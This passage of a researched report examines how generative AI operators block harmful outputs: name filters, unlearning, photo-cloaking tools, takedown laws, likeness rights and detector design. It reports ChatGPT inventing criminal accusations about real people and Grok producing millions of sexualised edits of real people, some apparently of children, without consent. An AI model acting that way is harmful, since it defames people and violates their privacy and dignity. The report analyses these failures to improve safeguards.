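A chatbot's text can harm someone by stating something false or private about them. The bluntest remedy is to block the person's name. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Some of the names were probably blocked because the people had objected to false statements about them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Turley, a law professor, had complained about an invented accusation of sexual harassment against him.

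OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the company restored the name within days. The other names stayed blocked at the time, but only in ChatGPT. The same models answered normally through OpenAI's interface for developers, which showed that the filter had removed nothing from the models themselves.

Blocking a name also affected everyone else who shared it. One David Mayer was a theatre historian who had already ended up on a US security list because a wanted militant had used the name as an alias. If 500 people share a name and one complains, a block also stops answers about the other 499. It even stops accurate answers about the person it protects. For example, ChatGPT could not summarise a news article that mentioned Hood's work as a mayor if the summary had to name him.

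A narrower filter would have to use clues such as profession or place to identify which David Mayer a sentence is about. Language models can often do this, but it adds another classification step that can make errors. OpenAI faced the same difficulty with filtering single facts. In April 2024, the privacy organisation noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and that a filter would block all information about the person.

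In March 2025, noyb filed another complaint, for a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had generated a false story that he murdered two of his sons, mixed with true details such as his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. Web search is less restrictive than blocking a name, since it replaces a false answer with a sourced one and doesn't affect other people with the same name. But noyb pointed out that the false association might still be in the model and could resurface when ChatGPT didn't search.

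Unlearning tries to change the model itself. A common method raises the model's error on texts about the person while holding it down on other texts:

loss = −L(forget) + λ·L(keep).

L is the error in predicting each text, and λ sets how strongly the developer protects everything else. Pratyush Maini and colleagues tested such methods in 2024 on 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Invented people are useful for testing because a developer can train a comparison model that has certainly never read about them. None of the methods tested was effective.

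Information about a real person is spread over many documents that the developer can't list. In 2024, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues built a benchmark around 200 famous people to test unlearning under this condition. Models that no longer answered direct questions about someone often still completed sentences with the facts they were supposed to have unlearned. Unlearning many people at once was harder than unlearning one, and could ruin the model. Some facts also concern more than one person. Removing the fact of whom a politician married also removes information about the spouse, who may not have requested it.

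Both benchmarks predate current models, but the problem they describe isn't limited to older models. It is in some ways easier to make a model forget a private person, because fewer documents mention her. But it is harder to test whether the model has forgotten her, because writing questions about what it may have learned requires first collecting the facts she wants forgotten.

### Changing one's own photographs

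People can also try to protect their photographs before publishing them, using programs that add a faint pattern that viewers hardly notice but that disrupts software that processes the image. Fawkes (Shawn Shan and colleagues, 2020) aims to make a face recogniser learn a wrong embedding for the person. PhotoGuard (Hadi Salman and colleagues, 2023) interferes with attempts to edit a picture. Anti-DreamBooth (Thanh Van Le and colleagues, 2023) is meant to disrupt the fine-tuning of a model to generate a person's likeness.

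Anti-DreamBooth looks for a small change δ to a photograph x that solves

max over δ of L(θ(x + δ), x), with no pixel changing by more than a set limit.

Here θ(x + δ) denotes the weights produced by fine-tuning a generator on the altered photograph, and L is the fine-tuned generator's error on the original. The program searches for the change δ that would make the resulting model worst at drawing the real face. This requires simulating the fine-tuning, and therefore guessing which model and method a stranger will use. A pattern designed for one version of Stable Diffusion may have much less effect on a different generator.

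The limit on pixel changes is also a compromise. A stronger pattern protects better but spoils the photograph, and people who post portraits usually care how they look.

Evan Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued in 2021 that the protection added to a published photograph has to withstand every later model. The person who publishes the photograph can't alter copies that others have already saved, and people who collect photographs can wait for better software. The researchers showed that newer face recognisers defeated patterns made for older ones, even without being designed to.

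Tools that protect artists' styles have similar weaknesses. In 2024, Robert Hönig and colleagues tested several, including the widely used Glaze, and found that simple, freely available image processing could bypass them. Protecting a likeness is a different task, but the tools for it rely on the same kind of faint pattern, so there is little reason to expect them to work better.

A user also has to protect nearly every picture. If 20 photographs are enough to train a likeness module and 200 unprotected ones are already online, protecting the next holiday album achieves nothing. Some tools need only one photograph, so a single unprotected portrait is enough, such as the one on the schoolteacher's staff page or one that a friend posted. Protection programs may still stop someone who casually tries one tool on one protected picture and gives up. They appeal to private people because they need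 no cooperation from the generator's developer and no biometric enrolment, but they can also give a false sense of security to someone who would otherwise not have posted the photograph.

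## How claims, consent and legal rules become blocks

The schoolteacher can't take back photographs that strangers have already saved, but she can ask a website to remove the beach picture once it appears there. Her chances depend on the type of claim she makes. Copyright owners, people shown in pictures and people who write content rules all use different procedures, each requiring different proof.

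### A copyright owner's claim

Most removal procedures are modelled on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. A copyright owner sends the site a signed notice that identifies the work, gives the location of the copy and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised it. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, a right to act for the owner. Nobody checks at this stage who owns the work, and a site that removes the copy promptly avoids liability for it. The uploader can answer with a counter-notice, and the site then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court.

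This procedure can help the schoolteacher only if she happens to own the copyright in the original photograph. The photographer normally owns it, so the teacher owns her selfies but probably not her staff portrait. Even with a selfie, she would have to argue that the beach picture copies the selfie, because copyright doesn't cover her face.

YouTube's Content ID applies the same kind of claim automatically. The owner supplies an audio or video file, YouTube computes a fingerprint from it, and software compares every upload with the stored fingerprints. When the software finds a match, it blocks the video, collects its advertising revenue for the owner or just tracks its audience, depending on what the owner chose in advance. YouTube gives access only to owners of large catalogues whose works users often upload. An uploader can dispute a claim, and the claimant has 30 days to respond. If the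 claimant upholds the claim and the uploader appeals, the claimant must either drop it or send a formal DMCA notice.

YouTube reported that Content ID generated about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed roughly 3.7 million of them (0.5%) and won 60% of those disputes, or about 2.2 million. The number of wrong claims could be higher or lower, because uploaders also win when the claimant fails to reply, and many people with a good case may never file a dispute.

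A match shows that two recordings are the same, but not that the claimant owns either of them. Two men in the United States collected more than $23 million in royalties by claiming other people's Latin music through Content ID, and a court sentenced one of them to nearly six years in prison in 2023. The software can also wrongly match generic material. In 2018 a musician who uploaded ten hours of white noise received five claims from owners of other white noise.

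Content ID works because the uploads are public. A generator returns a near-copy to a single user, so the copyright owner never sees it and can't complain. To offer the same protection, the generator's operator would have to accept reference files from copyright owners and compare each output with them before showing it.

### Rules that need no complainant

The provider writes the rule against gore and blocks whatever its detector flags, so nobody has to complain first. An actor who posed covered in fake blood can't lift the block by consenting to the picture. The outcome of an appeal depends on what the picture shows and where it appears, for instance whether a close-up of a wound comes from a surgical lesson that the rule exempts.

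Legislatures write such rules too, and they can't correct a badly worded one as quickly as a company can. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which alters pictures to make people appear undressed, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, has no sympathy for the apps or for xAI, but he considers the law hugely overbroad and probably unconstitutional (Masnick, 2026). A court may well agree with the law's aim and still strike it down for covering too much.

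The EU's Digital Services Act gives uploaders the same route of appeal whatever the type of harm. A platform must explain why it removed something. All but the smallest platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and they may not decide them by software alone. These duties protect people whose posts a platform has removed, but someone whose prompt a generator refuses often gets only a short message.

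### A person's claim

YouTube's likeness detection matches faces much as Content ID matches copyrighted material, but it doesn't remove videos automatically. Once a creator opts in and enrolls, the software lists possible matches for her to review, and she can request removals under YouTube's privacy rules. A reviewer then considers whether the video is synthetic and realistic, whether it clearly identifies her, and whether it is parody or has some other public value.

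YouTube warned creators at the launch that the list might include genuine clips of them. An interview and a deepfake can contain the same face, so a face match is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a match with a whole film. People outside the programme can use the same privacy process, but they have to find the video themselves.

| Step | Copied work | Unsafe category | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
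| Who starts it | Copyright owner | Provider or legislature | The person shown |
| Proof | Rights and a reference file | None from an individual | Identity document and selfie |
| What the operator stores | Fingerprint of the file | Rule or classifier | Face template |
| What a match suggests | Same recording | Forbidden content | Same face |
| Usual result | Automatic block, payment or tracking | Automatic block or review | List for the person to check |
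| Grounds for appeal | Licence, fair use, wrong owner | Exempt context, misread picture | Consent, parody, genuine footage |

### What developers ask of owners and people

Developers of generators have to decide which people to protect by default and which to protect only if they opt out. In 2023, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 refused to draw public figures by name or to imitate living artists. According to OpenAI's March 2025 system card for image generation in GPT-4o, that product still refused to imitate living artists but allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out.

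The rule on artists gives more protection than copyright, which generally doesn't cover style. But it ends when the artist dies, while copyright in the paintings lasts for decades longer. The opt-out for public figures suits a film star with an agent, but a private person may never learn that the product exists and would have to repeat the request to every other developer.

OpenAI's video app Sora, which launched with the Sora 2 model in September 2025, blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in by recording themselves for a feature called cameo. They could then choose who could use their likeness, withdraw that permission later and delete videos that other users had made with it. OpenAI at first allowed fictional characters unless their owners opted out. After studios complained, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners controls closer to the opt-in for real people.

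Neither default covered dead people. Sora could depict historical figures, even though they could not record a cameo. OpenAI stopped videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in October 2025 at his estate's request. In March 2026 it announced that it would close Sora, and the permissions users had recorded there don't carry over to other companies' generators.

Other developers use broader rules instead of asking about consent. According to Google's developer documentation, its Imagen generator let customers allow no people, adults only, or people of all ages, and had a separate filter for realistic celebrities. X, the social network that offers xAI's Grok chatbot, responded to a scandal in January 2026 by barring Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. A blanket ban is easier to enforce than a consent check, but it stops users from editing pictures of themselves.

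Outsiders can check some of these promises against published results for unsafe categories. OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives failure rates for gore and sexual content, but none for copied works and no separate rate for real people. OpenAI therefore provides much less evidence that its rules on artists and public figures work.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the main US federal law on synthetic pictures of people, covers only intimate images, whether real or generated. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces the law's removal rules, platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to submit requests. They must take down an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request.

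People need little proof to request the removal of an intimate image published without their consent. Playboy's removal page, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, requires a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that its publication was not consensual, and contact details. The person doesn't have to upload identification or another photograph. This limits how much personal data they hand over, but it also gives the platform little evidence for checking the claim.

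The Act provides no counter-notice, and it protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. A platform in doubt therefore has a strong incentive to remove the image. This is easy to defend when the image is a stolen nude photograph, which can spread widely in two days, but harder when a rival falsely reports a performer's legitimate work.

Enforcement has so far mostly been warnings. On 20 May 2026 the FTC wrote to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. Its published letter template states that staff have reason to believe the recipient has failed to comply, which is an allegation rather than a finding. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per offence. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told people to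 report platforms that miss the deadline, which should help the agency find them.

The Justice Department has gone further against publishers, seizing several domains in June, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). None of this helps the schoolteacher, because the beach picture contains no nudity.

### The NO FAKES bill

The U.S. Senate bill *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as reported by the Judiciary Committee on 24 June, would give every individual a right to authorise realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance. People would be liable for making an unauthorised replica public but not for generating one in private.

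The bill largely spares makers of general-purpose generators. It covers a tool only if the tool's main purpose is to imitate specific people without permission, if it has little other commercial use, or if it is marketed for that purpose. A LoRA module trained on one woman's face would probably be covered, while the base model it runs on would not. OpenAI is among the bill's supporters, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026), and this limited coverage may help explain why.

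To have a replica removed, she would send the site a signed notice that names her, locates the material and states in good faith that its use is unauthorised and that no exclusion applies. The bill would require the site to act as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible", with no fixed deadline.

Sites that mainly show users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the replica's "digital fingerprint", which the bill defines as an identifier so specific that a false match is effectively impossible. The site would only have to search for copies of that file, not for the schoolteacher's face. This avoids the errors of face matching, but if someone generates a second beach picture, it will have a new fingerprint, and she will have to find it and complain again.

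A site can miss even copies of the original file. An exact hash doesn't match a cropped copy, and although a site may choose a technique that tolerates more changes, the definition limits how far it can go. The site also has to match fingerprints only for copies uploaded after it has processed the notice, so if the picture is already in 40 places on the site, she has to point to each of them.

An individual who published a replica would owe damages of at least $5,000 per work. A site would owe at least $25,000 per work if it had made a good-faith effort to meet its duties, and otherwise $5,000 for every copy or display, up to $750,000 per work.

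The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the AI deepfakes bill on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On 30 September its co-sponsor Marsha Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets a single senator stop a bill. Ted Cruz stopped it, though he had voted for it in committee (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). He wanted more work on free speech. Chris Coons, the other lead sponsor, replied that the bill had already been through hearings and committee revisions and was readier than any other AI bill.

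### European rules

The EU's Digital Services Act lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content, but other laws determine what is illegal. Denmark's government circulated a draft of one such law in July 2025. It would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after death. The draft exempts satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is disinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests.

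Copyright owners have a stronger position under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which requires large sharing platforms to make best efforts to keep a work off the site once its owner has supplied the necessary information. The EU's Court of Justice upheld this duty in 2022, on the condition that filters can adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. That is hard to do, because a fingerprint matches a film clip equally well in a pirated copy and in a review.

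Data protection law can require a platform to check for consent before publication. In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Russmedia*, which concerned a false advertisement that used a woman's photographs and telephone number to offer sexual services in her name. The court held that an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before it publishes them, and must check that the advertiser is the person whose data appear or has that person's explicit consent. These checks can protect a victim before any harm occurs. However, the judgment concerned a marketplace, and the same checks would be an enormous task for a social network.

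The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires disclosure rather than consent. Since August 2026, its Article 50 has required those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for evidently artistic or satirical works. A clearly labelled beach picture would comply with Article 50 even if the schoolteacher objected to it.

### Should people own their likeness?

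A likeness right would fill gaps in existing US law. Defamation requires a damaging falsehood, copyright in a photo usually belongs to the photographer, and many state likeness laws deal mainly with commercial use. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents the bill as protecting ordinary people as well as artists from scammers and online predators.

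Critics worry that the bill could restrict parody. On the Senate floor, Cruz asked whether it might cover satire like *The Onion*'s or the AI-generated pictures that President Trump posts. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* lists Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt as the senators who raised First Amendment (free speech) concerns at the committee vote. The bill does exclude parody, satire, commentary, documentaries and news, except where a replica shows sexually explicit conduct.

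These exclusions would protect a parodist better in court than on a platform. Suppose a site is 95% sure that a clip is lawful parody. Ignoring the notice carries a 5% chance of owing $25,000, an expected cost of $1,250 plus lawyers' fees, while removing the clip costs almost nothing. The bill limits the damages for a site that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica, but a clip can be a digital replica and still be parody. Extending this protection to sites that reasonably believed an exclusion applied would be a modest change and would answer much of Cruz's objection.

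A politician might also report embarrassing but authentic news footage as a deepfake. The bill doesn't cover authentic recordings, but a moderator can't always tell whether one is authentic. A clip removed by mistake and restored two weeks after an election has lost most of its value.

The bill would make anyone who knowingly misrepresents a material point in a notice liable for at least $25,000 per notice. Senders who fail to consider in good faith whether an exclusion applies would be treated as having acted knowingly. This would deter false claims more strongly than the DMCA, under which US courts have generally required proof that the sender didn't actually believe the claim.

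Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* explains that earlier drafts gave uploaders no formal way to contest a removal, and that the 2026 bill adds a counter-notice modelled on the DMCA. But the bill demands more of the uploader than of the person complaining, who can sign electronically. The uploader must sign by hand before a notary, swear to the claim under penalty of perjury, give an address and accept a US court's jurisdiction. An anonymous satirist would therefore have to reveal her identity to the person she mocked. Even then, the site could choose not to restore the clip, and if it did, it would have to wait at least 14 days.

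The remaining objection is about surveillance of uploads. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) stated that platforms would have to monitor all AI-generated likeness content. The bill's reported text contradicts this, since it rules out any general duty to monitor except for the removal duties, including fingerprint matching. The worry still has some basis, because a site can find a matching upload only by computing a fingerprint for every new file. Large platforms already do this for copyright, but a small forum would have to buy or build the software.

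On balance, there is a good case for some likeness right, particularly for private people who have no other claim. But the bill's procedure favours people who can pay someone to keep searching for new pictures and sending notices.

### What one claims system could share

An operator could handle most of the paperwork in one place, with the same form, check on a sender's authority, message to the uploader, deadline and appeals queue for every harm. It could also keep a single index of removed files, since recognising a file again doesn't depend on why it was removed.

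The reason for a block also determines which exceptions apply. The owner of a work can sell a licence to use it or limit the licence to one country, and a single song may have several owners who all have to agree. Using a person's likeness requires that person's consent to the particular use. The NO FAKES bill would let a living adult license a replica for at most ten years, in a signed agreement that describes the intended uses, but never sell the right outright. A ban on gore applies whether or not the people in the picture consent, and only the rule's own exemptions can lift it.

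Suppose an operator has blocked a photograph, the beach picture and a close-up of a wound. A magazine then buys a licence for the photograph, the schoolteacher wants to use the beach picture on her own holiday card, and a medical school wants the close-up for a lecture. Each request may be valid, but only for that user and that purpose. To grant any of them, the operator needs a record of why it blocked the file and who can permit an exception, because a fingerprint contains neither.

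## Outputs that fall under two definitions at once

Sexual images of real people made without their consent, often called non-consensual intimate images, count as both harmful content and misuse of a person's likeness. Neither a nudity filter nor a face matcher can identify this harm alone. The filter gives a fake nude of a schoolteacher the same score as a film still of a consenting actress, because both show a naked body, and the face matcher gives the fake the same score as the teacher's staff portrait.

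### Combining two detectors

Suppose each detector catches 90% of its own target, independently of the other. If the software blocks a picture only when both detectors fire, it blocks 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the harmful pictures. If it blocks a picture when either detector fires, it blocks 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% of them, but also a very large number of lawful pictures. The table shows the results for 1,000 pictures of each kind, assuming that each detector also fires on 1% of the pictures it should ignore. An "enrolled" person has given the operator a reference photograph.

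| Picture | Blocked if both fire | Blocked if either fires |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, enrolled person, no consent | 810 | 990 |
| Sexual, enrolled person, with consent | 810 | 990 |
| Sexual, consenting adult who isn't enrolled | 9 | 901 |
| Ordinary portrait of an enrolled person | 9 | 901 |

The first two rows are identical because neither detector measures consent. A performer who enrols so that the operator can find fakes of her would lose her own work at the same rate, unless the operator also records what she has agreed to.

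The 81% figure changes little if the detectors' errors are related. The stricter rule catches up to 90% if both detectors miss the same dark or stylised pictures, and 80% if they never miss the same picture. Enrolment matters far more. If only one victim in ten has enrolled, the stricter rule catches about 9% of the harmful pictures, including a few that it catches only because of false matches.

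### The Grok edits

On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature that let users alter photographs with xAI's chatbot Grok. According to SpaceDaily, users could do this with a request such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes". The Grok account then posted the result publicly. Users needed no fine-tuned module, and the person in the photograph didn't have to be famous. heise's *Analyses* mentions pictures of Taylor Swift and Kamala Harris, and a selfie in which Grok undressed a student, which was still online days later.

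The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before Elon Musk posted about the feature. The data came from a company that collects posts. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) counted as sexualised, which scales up to about three million. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. The sampling error for the 65% is less than a percentage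 point. The estimate for children is less certain, because a count of 101 is compatible with a true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's definition of "sexualised" matters more than its sampling. CCDH counted underwear and swimwear as sexualised, along with sexual positions and bodily fluids, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. It did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether the people shown had consented, as Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images* notes. Musk reposted generated pictures of himself and of Bill Gates in bikinis. A classifier would score the two alike, but only the picture of Musk had its subject's evident approval.

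A third study, by the research group AI Forensics, used 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people presented as women. All three studies indicate that Grok produced sexualised pictures on a huge scale, but none measured how many showed an identifiable person who had not consented.

X first limited image generation on the site to paying users, which reduced the number of pictures without checking what they showed. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. This rule combines a person test with a category test. The person test is simplified because the software only has to detect that an uploaded photograph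 shows a real person, which requires no gallery of faces. The software also doesn't have to check for consent, because the ruleforbids these edits for everyone.

The ban had gaps. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X would stop the edits in jurisdictions where they are illegal. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the standalone Grok app reportedly still undressed people. On 15 January, anyone could still view 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample. According to a Reuters report relayed by The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Grok later still produced sexualised images when users stated that the person had not consented, which is information that detectors usually lack.

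*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points to failures inside the company. X had filed three annual risk reports under the Act, none of which mentioned Grok. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal case against X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, shows that the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued provisional findings. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It may find it harder to act against the standalone Grok app, because current UK law restricts action against chatbots that aren't part of a platform,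 as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December, almost a year after the edits began.

### The EU ban on nudification

The EU has since amended its AI Act to ban some AI systems whose outputs both misuse a person's likeness and fall into a harmful category of content. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million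 or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

The ban applies only when every condition is met, like the rule that requires both detectors to fire. It therefore doesn't cover lawful adult content or ordinary portraits. But it probably doesn't cover an edit that puts someone in a bikini either, so it might not have applied to a large part of CCDH's three million images.

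The law also exempts edits that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts or alter a sexual activity already shown. To apply the exemption, a program has to compare the result with the uploaded picture, because a filter that examines only the result can't tell what the edit changed. If a nudity detector scores the upload 0.85 and the result 0.87, the user may have changed only the background. If the scores are 0.05 and 0.87, the edit has probably removed someone's clothes.

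A ban on providers also has to be enforced against them. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU just after its ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images then online. Another 22 had "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. These pages need not contain sexual images, so a nudity filter could pass them even though their purpose is obvious.

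### Hashes of known images

Hash-sharing services address the same harm by matching specific images. StopNCII, which the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline runs, lets an adult select an intimate image on her own phone or computer. The software computes a hash on the device and adds only that hash to a shared list. Participating platforms then check the pictures on their sites against the list. StopNCII never receives the picture, unlike the earlier Facebook scheme, and the platforms don't need a template of her face. By submitting the hash, she also tells platforms that she doesn't consent to the image being shared, which no detector can determine from the image itself.

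Listing an image's hash so that participating sites can block it works for a private photograph that a former partner threatens to publish, because the person pictured probably has a copy and can list it before it spreads. She has to find a fake before she can list it. A second request to the generator can also produce a picture too different to match the first one's hash. The list can therefore stop a known image from spreading on participating sites, but it can't stop someone from making a new one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's duty to remove identical copies has the same limit.

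Image editors could use hashes earlier, when a user uploads a photo. If the schoolteacher listed her staff portrait, an editor could reject requests to undress her in it, and one hash would block any number of different fakes. StopNCII isn't designed for this, since it takes intimate images rather than ordinary portraits. She would also have to list every portrait of herself that strangers could find.

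### Memorised photographs of private people

Suppose a generator returns a near-copy of a hospital photograph from its training data, and the patient is recognisable. Copy matching can detect the reproduced photograph, and face matching can detect the patient's likeness.

| Output | Copy matcher | Face matcher, if she has enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the photograph | Match | Match |
| Mirrored near-copy | May miss it | Probably a match |
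| Same scene, different face | Probably a partial match | No match |
| Her face in a new scene | No match | Match |

The copy matcher has a practical advantage for a private person, because the developer already holds the training photographs and can compare outputs with them, whereas the patient has probably never given anyone a reference picture of her face.

A copy match doesn't settle Ann Graham Lotz's claim, however. The copyright holder licensed the memorised photograph of her, but permission to redistribute a photograph is not the same as the sitter's consent. A developer could apply a stricter rule whenever the matched training image contains a face, and block the copy even where copyright allows it. The software would need to detect the face but not identify the person.

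Steering the generator away from the photograph, as Safe Denoiser did with the Lotz portrait, may still leave the person recognisable, so the operator would have to run a face comparison on the new picture too.

Kim and colleagues mention another approach, differentially private training, which adds noise during training to limit memorization but often noticeably lowers image quality. In its strictest form, leaving out any one training example changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more protection. If a person appears in k photographs, leaving out all of them can change the probability by a factor of up to e^(kε). When ε is 0.5, that limit is about 1.6 for one photograph and about 22,000 for twenty. A guarantee strong enough to prevent copies of individual portraits may therefore offer almost no protection for the person's likeness.

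### Characters, logos and styles

A generated picture can show a copyrighted character without being close to any existing drawing, but a character is a far narrower target than a category such as gore. In *DC Comics v. Towle*, a 2015 case about replicas of the Batmobile, a US appeals court held that copyright protects a character only if it has physical as well as conceptual qualities, is recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and is especially distinctive. Recognition matters for a person's likeness too, but a character has an owner who can sell the rights. The Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* (1928) has been out of US copyright since 2024, while later versions are still protected, so a detector that reports only "Mickey Mouse" doesn't give enough information to decide whether the picture shows a protected version.

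Rights holders may want a whole brand or series blocked. *DYME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) tests this with a benchmark organized by brand, series and character. Most erasure methods produce one edited model that suppresses every listed character for every prompt, and they get worse as the list grows. DYME instead trains a small LoRA adapter for each character and activates only those that a request involves. If the list covers all of Disney and the prompt mentions only Mickey Mouse, only the Mickey Mouse adapter is active. With one character erased per picture, DYME's combined accuracy stayed above 90% as the list grew.

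Adapters that are active at the same time can interfere with each other, especially if their characters look alike. During training, DYME therefore gives each pair of adapters a reward of 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the changes they make to the model's internal signals. The reward is 0 for changes in the same direction, 1 for perpendicular changes and 2 for opposite ones. As written, the formula favours opposite changes, which would partly cancel out when both adapters are active. A second constraint, on the adapters' weights, aims directly for perpendicular changes.

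DYME also needs a list of the characters to suppress for each request. A name search can supply that list when the prompt says "Mickey Mouse", but not when it describes a mouse in red shorts. Pham and colleagues measured how far a concept extends beyond its usual wording by adding random noise to the embedding of a prompt for a church. A classifier still had "church" among its top five guesses for 91% of the images at a noise ratio of 0.3, and for 54% at 0.5. If characters behave the same way, erasing the exact name leaves a wide range of nearby prompts that still produce the character.

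A logo is a specific item that can appear in any scene, so a matcher that compares whole pictures may miss one on a T-shirt. The legal wrong is also different, because trade mark infringement depends mainly on whether buyers could be misled about who made or approved something. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge found limited trade mark infringement because early versions of Stable Diffusion had put Getty's or iStock's watermark on some generated pictures. The rest of such a picture could be entirely new.

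Style is defined even more loosely. To enforce a rule like OpenAI's against imitating living artists, a detector has to recognise a style across many subjects and identify the artist. The operator then has to check from another source whether the artist is alive.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated Safe Denoiser on four versions of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, a case between copying a work and imitating a style. They gave no scores, so the demonstration is evidence that the method can be applied to such a case, but not of how reliably it works. If all four versions serve as references, a wide bandwidth averages them and pushes the output away from what they share, such as the figure and the wavy sky. A narrow bandwidth protects each version separately and may allow a fifth. Neither setting defines Munch's style, because the references don't include his other paintings.

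### What detectors have to pass on

Overlapping cases are easier to decide if each detector passes on its score instead of a yes or no. For example, picture A might score 0.55 for nudity and 0.95 for a face match, while picture B scores 0.65 and 0.62. If the software blocks only pictures that score above 0.6 on both, it blocks B and lets A through. But if the scores are accurate and independent probabilities, A has a 52% chance of being a nude picture of that person, while B has only a 40% chance.

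The order of the checks affects privacy. If the nudity detector runs first and flags 2% of pictures, the face matcher has to process only those, so it never scans most bystanders' faces. If the rule blocks a picture only when both detectors flag it, this order doesn't change which pictures are blocked, because the other 98% would have been let through anyway.

When the output is an edited photograph, the face matcher can compare it with the upload and needs no gallery. If the face is the same and the edit shows more of the body, the remaining question is whether the person consented. The platform may have some evidence about this, because it can see when a user asks to edit a photograph from someone else's post. That doesn't prove a lack of consent, but it is a good reason to refuse a sexual edit until the person in the photograph agrees.

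A copy matcher has to report the work it found, the version, and where it appears in the picture, so that the operator can look up who may license it. The operator must also keep this result separate from those of the other checks. A licence from Disney can clear a drawing of Mickey Mouse, but a photographer's licence for a picture of a hospital patient settles only the copyright claim and not the patient's objection.

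## Measuring whether a safeguard works

An operator who keeps such records still needs to know how often the safeguard fails. A single failure rate can't cover all three kinds of harm, because both a failure and an average mean something different for each.

### What to count for each harm

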